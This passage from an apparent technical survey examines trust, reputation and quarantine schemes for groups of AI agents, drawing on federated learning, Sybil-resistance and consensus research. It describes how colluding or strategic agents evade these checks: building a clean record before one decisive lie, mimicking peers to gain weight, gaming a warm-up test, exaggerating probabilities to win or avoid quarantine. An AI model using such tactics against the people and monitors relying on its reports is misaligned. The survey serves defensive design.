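*The Controllability Trap* proposes resetting beliefs instead. If an agent's beliefs diverge too far and it resists its operator's corrections, the system resets the agent's confidence in the disputed assessments to neutral. The agent then rebuilds those assessments from sources the operator has approved and keeps its other beliefs. This would keep E in the group but erase its conclusion about the intruder, and E couldn't reach that conclusion again unless the log was an approved source.

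All these routes assume that an agent keeps its identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can otherwise return under a new one. An agent with a score of 0.20 would benefit from this if newcomers start at 0.50.

### How trust recovers when nobody is isolated

*Trust Between AI Agents* measures how trust recovers in a game where the suspected agent keeps playing. Four agents need a four-part password to escape, and each knows one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another part. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, or a random agent if nobody submits a password. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that sets when it is wrong.

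The number of checks per game measures distrust. The first column below gives the baseline for a model with no memory of earlier games. The last column covers the ten games after the scripted teammate's single early failure, during which it made no more mistakes.

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
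| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Most models became less suspicious as the teammate kept giving correct answers, but more slowly than they had come to trust a teammate with a clean record. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as often as if it had no history with the team.

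Failures close together did more lasting damage to trust. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at the teammate that had failed. When the two failures came four games apart, the share was 24 percent, about what it would be if Sonnet checked all its teammates equally. A single outage can cause a burst of errors, so agents that react this way may overestimate how unreliable a teammate is.

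Suspicion could also spread to agents that had done nothing wrong. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the culprit, while Opus and Sonnet checked the whole team. Frequent checking didn't make agents safer. In the games with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked three times as often as GPT-5.1, but its survival rate was 44 percent, compared with GPT-5.1's 84 percent. Almost all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's eliminations happened because nobody submitted a password.

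The study used only five to ten runs per condition and simple arithmetic puzzles, so the differences between models are tentative. But the suspect could regain trust only because it stayed in the game and kept giving right answers, which the other agents would not have seen if they had quarantined it.

### What the remaining agents lose

Isolating an agent also affects the remaining agents, because messages that passed through it no longer arrive. Suppose six agents form a ring, and each agent averages its belief with those of its two neighbours every round. Their disagreement eventually shrinks by a third per round. If the group removes one agent, the other five form a line. If each still gives every remaining neighbour a weight of one third, disagreement eventually shrinks by only 13 percent per round, and reducing it to a hundredth takes about 34 rounds instead of 12. Removing the middle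 agent of the line would leave two pairs that can't reach each other and may never agree.

*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) lists as a drawback of methods that detect and remove agents that they need more connections among the sound ones. Fewer links reduced accuracy in GUARDIAN's tests. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 groups scored 57.3 percent when each agent was linked to three-quarters of the others, and 52.2 percent when it was linked to a quarter.

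### Sound outliers in federated learning

The problem of excluding sound outliers arose earlier in federated learning, where several organisations train one shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. To protect the model from faulty participants, many servers ignore or discount changes that differ from the rest, which can also exclude sound ones.

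Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that these rules can fail even when no participant is faulty. They split images of handwritten digits unevenly among 20 participants and made some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 89.9 percent, and taking the median of every parameter reached 80.4 percent. The models trained with Krum and the median learned only the most common digits, because the few participants with rare digits looked like outliers.

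Their remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying the rule, so that the rule doesn't keep ignoring the same participants. However, one faulty participant contaminates its whole group's average, so with groups of two, the share of contaminated inputs can double.

*ProDiGy* (2025) confirms that faulty updates become harder to tell from honest ones as data becomes more uneven. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules on medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. Several of the rules gave less weight to whichever participant had the most unusual updates, regardless of how much data it had. This was the smallest hospital, with 30 patients, in the heart-disease data, and the centre with 53 percent of the images in the skin-lesion data. The median rule gave that centre about half the influence it would have had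 under an equal split, and accuracy fell from 49.6 to 44.3 percent with no attacker present.

Malkani also measured what a group loses when a valuable member leaves. When the largest skin-image centre turned hostile, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 13 points under robust rules that ignored the amount of data. Training without that centre showed that 7.5 to 10.4 points of the loss came from the missing honest data, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points from the attack. A wrongful quarantine would deprive the group of the honest data without preventing any attack. It would also harm the excluded member, since some centres' accuracy on their own patients was up to 42 points lower when they stayed out.

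Limiting a participant's influence often worked better than discarding its update. Centered clipping shortens any update that is too far from a reference point but still counts it. Without attackers, it stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two of Malkani's datasets and beat it by 2.5 points on the third. But clipping can give biased results when data differ greatly and there are many outliers, as Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. *FUSE* (2026) uses a small set of trusted, labelled examples, and its experiments test whether screening keeps the honest participants for whom the shared model works worst.

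## Collusion, false identities and strategic reporting

An attacker that controls enough agents can decide who counts as an outlier, and the group may then quarantine its sound members. Suppose the server in the five-agent example is clean, E is faulty, and an attacker adds four agents that also report 0.90. Five of the nine reports are now 0.90, so the group's median is 0.90. The divergence from that median is 0.531 bits for A and C, 0.459 for B, 0.397 for D, and 0 for the five agents that are wrong.

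With the linear rule and a threshold of 0.5, the group immediately quarantines A and C and settles on about 0.77. With the exponential rule (k = 5) and a threshold of 0.3, it quarantines all four sound agents and settles on 0.90.

The median rises only from 0.15 to 0.20 with two colluders, which gives little warning before it jumps to 0.55 with three and 0.90 with four. A would stay at 0.14 if it used its own belief as the reference, but it would then also ignore five honest agents that had all read the log.

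### False praise, slander and Sybil identities

Colluding agents can also manipulate reputations directly. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, an agent with 18 good ratings and 2 bad ones scores 0.86. If five colluders each add ten false bad ratings, its score falls to 0.26. Fifty false good ratings raise an agent with 2 good ratings and 18 bad ones from 0.14 to 0.74.

Requiring a real transaction behind every rating doesn't stop colluders, because they can trade with each other. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for markets in which agents pay each other, limits such trading by requiring a deposit for each identity and giving more weight to the variety of an agent's trading partners than to the volume of its trade. It also freezes an agent's reputation if its trade is spread over its partners in an unnatural pattern. *AGNT2* acknowledges that the deposits offer less protection against an attacker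 as rich as a state.

A single party may control all the colluding agents. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants. These false participants, called Sybil identities, are already common in markets for AI agents. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of three blockchains that use ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them. The study flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as members of coordinated Sybil campaigns. The median cost of pushing an agent's score past the study's trust threshold was between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

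A better formula for a public score cannot fully solve the problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who gave them. An attacker can therefore copy the whole network using false identities, and the copy of the best-rated agent will score as well as the original.

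Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which asymmetric functions, which calculate trust from one agent's point of view, do resist Sybil identities. Suppose A trusts B up to 50 units, B trusts X up to 2 units, and A's trust in X is the largest amount that can flow from A to X along such links. X can create a thousand identities that trust each other without limit, but A's trust in any of them still can't exceed 2 units, because it has to pass through the link from B to X.

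*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. A provider's rating depends on the payment paths that connect it to a buyer's existing trusted network, so different buyers can see different ratings. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending. It was also about 23 times as hard as manipulating collaborative filtering, which rates providers according to what similar buyers chose. However, because ratings depend on payment paths, a good provider with no path to the buyer looks the same as a new Sybil identity.

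A 2011 proof showed that reputation mechanisms with three particular properties can't prevent a highly profitable kind of Sybil attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* finds that this result no longer holds under stricter definitions of the attacker's benefit.

A divergence score that uses A's own belief as the reference is asymmetric too, but it doesn't limit the combined weight of many identities. If 20 Sybil identities report 0.30 to A, each report is only 0.047 bits from A's belief and gets nearly full weight. A's estimate then rises from 0.14 to 0.27, even though no single report looks suspicious.

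### How many lies a deviation test survives

Buchegger and Le Boudec's deviation test, which rejects second-hand reports that differ too much from the receiver's own rating, has a known breaking point. Mundinger and Le Boudec (2008), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, modelled an honest device that is rating another device. It sometimes observes that device directly and sometimes hears from a liar, which always claims that the device never behaves well. The lies have no lasting effect as long as their share of all the observations stays below:

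critical share = (θ − d) / (θ − d + ω · d)

Here θ is how often the rated device really behaves well, d is the largest difference the test tolerates, and ω is the weight of a second-hand report relative to a direct observation. In the main example, θ is 0.8, d is 0.4 and ω is 1, so the critical share is one half.

The change is sudden because the share of lies determines whether the honest device's rating can recover after falling below 0.4, where the lies pass the test. If 40 percent of observations are lies, the direct observations still pull the rating up towards 0.48. Once it rises above 0.4, the test starts rejecting the lies, and the rating recovers to 0.8. If 60 percent are lies, the rating settles at 0.32, and the lies keep passing. In simulations above the critical share of lies, the rating moved back and forth between the true level and the false one, because old observations faded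 and chance could carry the rating across 0.4.

Giving less weight to second-hand reports raises the critical share. It is one third when ω is 2, and 91 percent when ω is 0.1, the constant Buchegger and Le Boudec used. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for teams of language-model agents that similarly discounts second-hand reports about a peer so that they can't overwhelm direct experience.

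These percentages are shares of observations, not of agents, so a single liar can exceed the limit if the honest device rarely observes anything itself. An agent that never checks anything directly has no protection. The model also assumes that the liar always exaggerates as much as possible. Mundinger and Le Boudec point out that this makes lies easier to filter, and they left subtler lying to later work. False praise can also get through. If a device behaves well 80 percent of the time, a claim that it always does is off by only 0.2 and passes a test that tolerates 0.4.

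### Dropping the highest and lowest values

Trimmed consensus avoids trust scores altogether. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a version in which each agent repeats three steps:

1. It sorts the values it receives from its neighbours.
2. It drops the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of the values below its own. If there are fewer than F on either side, it drops all of those.
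3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With F = 1, agent A in the original server example drops E's 0.90 and averages the remaining values to get 0.14. The rule is applied afresh each round, so an agent that loses influence in one round can regain it in the next.

If sound agents follow this rule and no agent has more than F faulty neighbours, the sound agents' values stay within the range of their starting values. Whether they also reach agreement depends on the network. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. If F is 2 and everyone in one group starts with one value while everyone in the other starts with a different one, every agent discards both values it receives from the other group in every round. The groups never agree, even though no agent is faulty and an attacker would have to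 remove five agents to split the network.

LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. If up to F of each agent's neighbours may be faulty, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough to guarantee agreement. If at most F agents in the whole network are faulty, the necessary and sufficient condition is a related one that requires several agents, rather than just one, to have F + 1 neighbours outside their group.

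When every agent can communicate with every other, that condition is equivalent to having at least 2F + 1 agents. Nine agents can therefore tolerate four colluders, provided each colluder sends the same value to all its peers. Byzantine agents, which can send different values to different peers, raise the requirement to 3F + 1, so nine agents can tolerate only two. The nine-agent attack on the server example has five faulty agents, so if A drops the four highest values, one report of 0.90 always remains.

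Checking the robustness of an existing network means examining every pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to do it. A designer can instead start with a small, fully connected network that meets the condition for F faulty agents and link each new agent to at least 2F + 1 existing ones. In *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, Yuan and Ishii (2022) found that fewer links are enough if agents relay messages from beyond their immediate neighbours. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used the proof assistant Coq to check the conditions under which the rule leads to agreement.

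The guarantee doesn't determine which value in their range the sound agents will agree on. In a simulation with 14 agents, one malicious agent couldn't push the others outside their starting range, but it could have led them to any value inside it by repeating that value every round. This hardly matters if all the sound agents start between 0.10 and 0.20, but if one of them is an honest witness at 0.90, the attacker can choose from nearly the whole scale. Trimming also doesn't protect the witness. In the five-agent example, A to D all discard E's 0.90, while E follows the rule and moves to 0.34.

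### What one strategic agent can do

A single agent can gain influence by reporting what its peers expect. If it knows roughly what A believes, it can report the same and earn a perfect divergence score without examining any evidence.

It can then use that influence gradually. Suppose A to D accept any report within 0.20 of their own belief and average all the reports they accept, as in Hegselmann and Krause's model. They would ignore a liar that began by reporting 0.90. But if the liar first reports 0.30 and then stays 0.20 above their shared belief, it raises that belief by 0.04 per round. After ten rounds, all four think an intruder is more likely than not. Their belief would level off at 0.30 if each agent also gave a fifth of its weight to its own new evidence, which averages 0.14.

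Another strategy is to build a good record so that others will believe one important lie. An agent with 98 good ratings and no bad ones has a score of 0.99, and a lie lowers this only to 0.98. The agent may earn its ratings on trivial tasks and then lie about the one decision that matters. Software agents can build a record much faster than people can because they can complete many small transactions automatically. Forgetting old ratings, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, helps against an agent that keeps lying but not against one that needs to lie only once.

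### Why rewarding agreement produces conformity

Even agents that aren't malicious may report what others expect if a high trust score benefits them, for example by bringing them more work or keeping them out of quarantine.

Suppose an intruder is present 5 percent of the time, and each agent has a separate detector that is right 90 percent of the time. When E's detector signals an intruder, the chance that there is one rises to 32 percent, and the chance that any given peer's detector has also signalled is 36 percent. If E earns trust by matching its peers, it does better to report that there is no intruder, even if all its peers are honest. The other agents face the same choice, so they will all report "no intruder" whatever their detectors show. They will agree perfectly and trust each other fully, but their reports will contain no information.

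The same thing can happen without any agent making this calculation. If an operator keeps the agents with the highest trust scores and replaces the rest, the group will gradually fill with agents that agree. Some payment rules make truthful reporting the best strategy, but rewarding similarity does not.

### Hiding in the noise, and being too similar

Federated learning went through a similar contest between attackers and defenders. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that colluders can get past rules against unusual updates by keeping their own updates within the normal variation among honest participants.

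The arithmetic also applies to beliefs. Suppose 30 honest agents and 20 colluders each report a number, and the honest reports follow a bell curve. The colluders all report a value 0.84 standard deviations above the honest average. About six honest agents report a higher value and 24 a lower one, so the median of all 50 reports is the colluders' value. Excluding every agent at least that far from the honest average, in either direction, would remove the colluders but also about 40 percent of the honest agents. The shift is small, but in training it recurs every round and the errors add up.

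FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced in 2018, instead distrusts participants for being too similar. It compares the directions of their updates over time and gives less weight to those that closely match, because honest participants have different data while Sybil identities share a goal. In the server example, a rule like this would trust A and C least, because their reports are identical, and E most. It would catch five agents that all repeat 0.90 but miss a liar acting alone, a limitation that Fung and colleagues acknowledged. It could also penalise honest agents that run on the same language model.

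Later defences made small deviations harder to hide. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had each participant send a running average of its updates. Averaging shrinks the random differences between honest participants but not a bias that always points the same way.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both concerns for language-model agents that answer the same question and combine their answers. The system caps the total weight of agents that run on the same model, whether or not those agents are malicious. It also assesses each new answer before using it, so an agent can't rely on a good record alone. In one example, a geometry problem, three malicious agents with strong records could outvote seven that have the right answer.

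They tested the system with ten agents, three of them malicious, under seven kinds of attack. In one, the colluding agents gave different explanations for the same false conclusion, which would make them harder to catch by comparing wording. In another, they behaved well at first and attacked later.

| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
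|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (accuracy) | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming (share solved) | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Recognising emotions (F1) | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

MiniRep's gains are large only in mathematics. On programming tasks where attackers first built up a reputation, it beat every other method by one to three points in five of eight settings and tied in two. Each dataset had only 100 tasks, and the agents didn't debate before the system combined their answers. The cap depends on a reliable register of which agent runs on which model, so an operator able to falsify the register could get around the cap. MiniRep rates an answer partly by how well it agrees with the others, which could still count against a correct minority.

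### Testing a shared reputation service

A shared rating service gives attackers a single target, but it also lets agents learn from each other's experience. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built one called Cairn. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and submits a rating afterwards. Cairn combines the ratings using a version of Jøsang and Ismail's formula, in which evidence loses half its weight every three days. It then pulls scores that rest on little evidence towards 0.50, so a single very bad rating lowers a newcomer's score only to 0.46.

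Such fast forgetting also helps bad agents. After eight complete failures, an agent's score is about 0.21, but it returns to 0.46 if nobody uses the agent for nine days.

In simulations, Chard and colleagues mixed honest agents with several kinds of bad ones and repeated each test 100 times. Some bad agents always gave wrong answers. Slanderers did this too, and also rated every peer at zero. Colluders helped and praised only each other. Camouflaged agents behaved well at first and then gave only wrong answers. The scores were accurate when most raters were honest. For agents that were only sometimes right, the final scores differed from their true success rates by an average of 0.017.

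How agents chose whom to work with made a large difference to how well the system detected agents that always answered wrongly. The researchers measured detection by F1, which reaches 1 only if the system flags all of these agents and no others.

| How agents chose a peer | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| In proportion to trust scores | 0.94 |
| Only peers above a fixed threshold | 0.07 |

The threshold did badly because it cut off suspected liars before there was enough evidence to identify them. Putting them on probation instead would let evidence continue to accumulate.

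The system also detected 95 percent of camouflaged agents within the simulated period. Once flagged, these agents received little work, their bad ratings faded, and other agents tried them and flagged them again. Slander did almost no harm while slanderers were a clear minority, but as they approached half of the group, the system came to flag nearly all honest agents. Detection of colluders likewise collapsed once they were no longer a minority.

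Cairn's honest raters could see whether each answer was right. A scheme that compares beliefs would probably do worse against the same attackers, because its agents see only whether they agree with each other.

A field study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows that popularity can be a poor guide to quality. A language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 agents, and an agent's average rating had almost no correlation with the upvotes it received (0.03). A second model largely agreed with the first model's ratings (a correlation of 0.85), though two language models may share some biases.

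### One lie among many truths

An agent that is honest about nearly everything is hard to catch with a single score. Suppose a car shares the positions of 20 objects ten times and lies about the same object each time. It has made 190 true reports and 10 false ones, so its score under Jøsang and Ismail's formula is 0.95. Watching it for longer doesn't help, because the proportion of true reports stays the same. A separate score for each object would give the car 0.08 for the object it lies about.

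Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, developed an estimator on this principle in October 2026. It's called SABER, and it is for connected vehicles that share what their sensors detect. SABER works in four steps:

1. It keeps a general trust score for each vehicle.
2. For each combination of vehicle and nearby object, it keeps a running total that rises when the vehicle's report looks wrong and falls when it doesn't. A high total triggers a closer check.
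3. It compares the vehicle's reports on that object with the evidence from all the other vehicles, and gives this combination its own score.
4. It caps the vehicle's overall trust at the lowest of these separate scores.

The researchers tested SABER on simulated traffic with three to five vehicles, one of which was lying. They compared it with MATE, an earlier method that pools evidence about all the objects. The table shows results for attacks in which the lying vehicle altered its shared object list to misreport one object for ten frames.

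| Lie | Method | Attackers caught | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | MATE | 97% | 15% |
| Hiding a real object | SABER | 90% | 3% |
| Inventing an object | MATE | 11% | 10% |
| Inventing an object | SABER | 100% | 6% |

Making MATE's penalties four times as strong didn't close the gap. MATE then caught 36 percent of the attackers that invented objects and flagged 32 percent of the honest vehicles.

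Excluding a vehicle's own reports from the evidence used to judge it was essential to SABER. When the researchers included them and kept the same threshold, SABER caught under 6 percent of the attackers that hid an object and none that invented one. Groups that compare each agent with an average or median could easily leave that agent's own reports out of the calculation.

SABER also partly protects a lone witness. The weight of a contradiction depends on how strongly the other vehicles' evidence supports one conclusion, and it falls to zero if they have no useful evidence. In the server example, agents that hadn't seen the log would have no grounds for lowering their trust in E. But if they mistakenly treated ordinary-looking traffic as strong evidence that there was no intruder, E would still lose trust.

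SABER may miss lies that last only one or two frames, or an attacker that keeps switching targets. It was weaker against some attacks that altered sensor data before the system turned it into a list of objects, and caught only 49 percent of attackers in one of these tests. If just one honest vehicle can see the disputed object, SABER may be unable to tell whether that vehicle or the attacker is lying. The tests didn't include colluding vehicles, which could supply false evidence for each other.

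Capping overall trust at the lowest score makes sense on the road, where one hidden car can cause a crash. But in a research group, it would let a single dispute discredit everything else an agent reports. Hunter's subject-specific trust is meant to prevent this.

### Whether agents have an identity to rate

Every reputation system assumes that the agent with a good record yesterday is the same agent today. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents don't meet this condition, and that reputation therefore can't govern them. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of these without changing its name. They describe three ways to exploit this:

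- An operator earns a good reputation with one model and then quietly switches to another.
- An operator abandons an agent with a bad reputation and starts an identical one under a new name.
- An attacker copies a trusted agent, alters the copy and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

Their other main argument is that a bad reputation makes a person suffer and so gives them a reason to behave better, but a language model's parameters don't change when its rating falls, and its operator can erase any memory of the penalty. Hu and colleagues also cite Friedman and Resnick's result that a market in which new names cost nothing must either treat all newcomers badly or let cheats return with a clean record.

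Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's commercial services, whose operators are easy to identify. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, and not at all for agents that run without an owner. Better training might make agents more consistent, but it wouldn't stop operators from replacing or copying them. Agents that kept learning might remember a penalty, but their behaviour would also change more over time, making old ratings less useful.

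Other researchers treat the same weaknesses as engineering problems. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) identifies the missing component as a way to link a responsible user, the code an agent runs and a means of holding someone accountable. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes separate reputations for different kinds of software work, each based on explicit verification. A policy engine would use them to decide, for example, what checks a code change needs before merging.

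Hu and colleagues' argument is stronger against using reputation to punish agents than against using it to predict their behavior. Reviews of a smoke detector can't change how it behaves, but they still help people avoid a bad one. Similarly, the simulated agents in Cairn's tests didn't respond to their scores, but the scores still came close to the agents' true success rates. However, those agents kept fixed identities. Hu and colleagues note the same limitation in RepuNet, a reputation system for language-model agents, which they say succeeded under controlled conditions with stable agents and no manipulation.

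Their own proposal would make identities more stable by cryptographically tying an agent's name to its exact configuration and resetting its reputation whenever the configuration changed. It would also monitor agents' actions continuously and quarantine any agent that departed from its declared behaviour. They acknowledge that it's unclear how fine-grained the tie should be. An agent that learned from its work could never build a reputation if every change to its memory reset it, but if memory didn't count, an attacker could plant false memories in a trusted agent without affecting its score.

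A trust weight based on a single round of beliefs avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's past behavior. But it also gives a new Sybil identity as much influence as an agent with a long and accurate record if both report the same number.

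## Trust based on outcomes, evidence and incentives

An agent's record is useful to A only if it contains more than past agreement. The most direct thing to record is whether the agent's claims turned out to be true.

### Keeping score of checked claims

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes the Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT), a program that steps in when an agent writes a claim to shared memory that contradicts one already there. CRT uses no language model. It gives each of the two claims a score:

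score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

The evidence value depends on what kind of support CRT has verified. A fully relevant database record counts as 0.90, a tool's output as 0.85 and an agent's bare claim as 0.30. CRT ignores how confident the agent says it is. Trust is the share of the agent's checked claims on the same subject that were correct. An agent with no record on a subject starts at 0.50, even if its record on other subjects is good. If the scores of the old and new claims differ by less than 0.05, CRT keeps both, with the old one in use and the new one pending.

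Suppose A has written that the server is clean, based on a traffic counter, and E now writes that an intruder is inside, based on the log. If CRT treats the counter as tool output and the log as a database record, and the claims are equally recent, their scores differ by 0.017, so CRT keeps both. If E had been right on 90 percent of earlier security questions and A on 60 percent, the gap would grow to 0.117 and E's claim would replace A's. If E cited no evidence, its claim would lose to A's despite E's better record.

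For high-stakes decisions, CRT uses a more cautious trust value, the Wilson lower bound. If an agent was right on a share p of n checked claims, the bound is:

trust = [p + z²/2n − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

An agent that was right 90 times out of 100 gets a trust score of 0.83, one that was right 9 times out of 10 gets 0.60, and one that was right on its only claim gets 0.21. Trust also drifts back towards 0.50 with a half-life of 30 days, so after a month of inactivity, an agent at 0.90 falls to 0.70 and an unreliable agent at 0.10 rises to 0.30.

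In a test on synthetic memory tasks, CRT settled 58 percent of cases, and in 12.7 percent of those it chose a wrong claim although a correct one was available. With every agent's trust set to 0.50, CRT settled only 33 percent and made this mistake in 15.5 percent of them, so the trust records helped. A rule that always accepts the latest claim settled 97 percent, with a mistake rate of 23.3 percent. But CRT left more cases unsettled than this rule did, and when those count as failures, CRT was right 40 percent of the time and the latest-claim rule 57 percent.

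The evidence from real data is weaker. On rumours from Twitter, every version of CRT was right in at most 18 percent of the cases it settled, mainly because CRT judged each tweet's position with a crude word list. CRT also takes about 0.8 seconds to process a conflicting claim, which is too slow for the telecom simulation's 100-millisecond control loop.

### An attacker that passes the test

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested a trust scheme against an attacker. Groups of language-model agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer and rebut everyone else. The system's owner, who knew some of the answers, assigned each agent a trust weight and showed it next to the agent's messages. All agents except the attacker had instructions to follow the weights rather than the majority.

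The experiments tested two ways of setting the weights. With a warm-up, each agent first answers ten questions, and its weight is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so 80 percent accuracy gives 0.64. With sparse updates, every agent starts at 0.50, and the owner checks a random 20 percent of the real questions. In both cases, each agent answers before reading its peers' messages, and the owner grades that answer, so an agent can't earn trust by copying.

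The table shows how often the attacker got honest agents to abandon a correct answer. The adaptive attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up and answers them correctly.

| Model | No trust weights | Sparse updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and sparse updates, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
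| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed trust weights did far more harm than no weights once the attacker had earned a high weight. An attacker that answers all ten warm-up questions correctly gets a weight of 1.0, more than an honest agent that makes a few mistakes. Continued checking undid much of the damage, but for three of the five models the attacker still did better than it did without trust weights.

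The paper's mathematical model helps explain these results. In a group of N agents that all talk to each other, a completely stubborn attacker's share of the group's final average belief is:

share = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N · [1 − ψ(1 − w)])

Here w is the weight that others give the attacker, and ψ is how strongly they follow their peers instead of their own first belief. With six agents and ψ = 0.5, the attacker's share is 21 percent when w is 0.05, 31 percent when w is 0.20, and 48 percent when w is 0.60.

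Trust weights can't help in this model if all messages pass through the attacker. The attacker is then the other agents' only neighbour, so it gets all the weight they give to peers, and its share is 58 percent whatever its reputation. In experiments without trust weights, an attacker at the centre of a star-shaped network succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all agents could talk to each other.

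### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Counting right and wrong answers leaves out how sure an agent was. The Brier score takes this into account by squaring the error in the agent's stated probability. A lower score is better.

| Report | Score if there is an intruder | Score if there is no intruder |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| A cautious agent: 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E: 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

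Because E dissents confidently, it scores far above A if it is right and just as far below A if it is wrong. Its distance from the group does not affect its score.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. If E believes 0.90, reporting 0.90 gives an expected score of 0.09. Reporting 1.00 would give 0.10, and copying A's 0.10 would give 0.73. Under a rule that rewards low divergence from A, copying A would have been E's best choice.

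Over a series of questions, the score separates informed dissenters from reckless ones. An agent that always dissents with 0.90 confidence and is right 18 times out of 20 averages 0.09. If it is right only 14 times, it averages 0.25, no better than an agent that always reports 0.50. In the earlier example with shared traps, lone agents were right in about 9 percent of four-to-one splits. If they reported 0.90 each time, they would average 0.74.

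The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily. An agent loses 3.3 bits if it assigns a probability of 0.90 to a false claim and 10 bits if it assigns 0.999. This discourages false certainty, but one misread log could ruin an otherwise good record.

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only if agents care about their average score. Suppose the next task goes to whichever agent scores best on one question, and every agent believes the event has a 0.60 probability. If one agent reports 1.00 and the rest report 0.60, it beats them whenever the event happens, which is 60 percent of the time. It would only have tied with them by reporting honestly. A quarantine threshold could distort reports in a similar way, because an agent just below it may have nothing to lose by reporting an extreme probability.

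### Sending evidence instead of conclusions

Outcomes often arrive too late to settle the question at hand, but agents can still avoid some errors by changing what they send each other. In *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024), simulated agents that exchanged their full beliefs became more confident without learning anything.

If two agents started with the same assumption and each treats the other's belief as new evidence, they count that assumption twice, because it is part of both beliefs. Suppose both initially assign a 0.20 probability to an intruder, or odds of 1 to 4, and receive no evidence. If each multiplies its odds by the other's, both probabilities fall to 0.06 after one exchange and 0.004 after two.

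Çatal and colleagues had agents search a network of locations for a hidden object. When two agents slightly favored the same two locations at the start and couldn't move to check them, exchanging beliefs made them steadily more certain. In another simulation, four agents began with a strong belief that the object was in one wrong location. All of them eventually went there and saw no object, but the others' messages outweighed what each had seen.

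The remedy is to send only the likelihood, meaning how well the latest observation fits each hypothesis. In the server example, E would send only its log's factor of 36 in favour of an intruder, and A would reach the 0.80 calculated earlier. If A instead multiplied its odds by the odds implied by E's full belief of 0.90, it would count their shared starting point twice and reach only 0.50.

Sending likelihoods removed both problems in the simulations. But across all starting positions, agents that sent likelihoods found the object about as often as those that sent beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. Sending likelihoods instead of beliefs may therefore help most when agents already share a mistaken belief.

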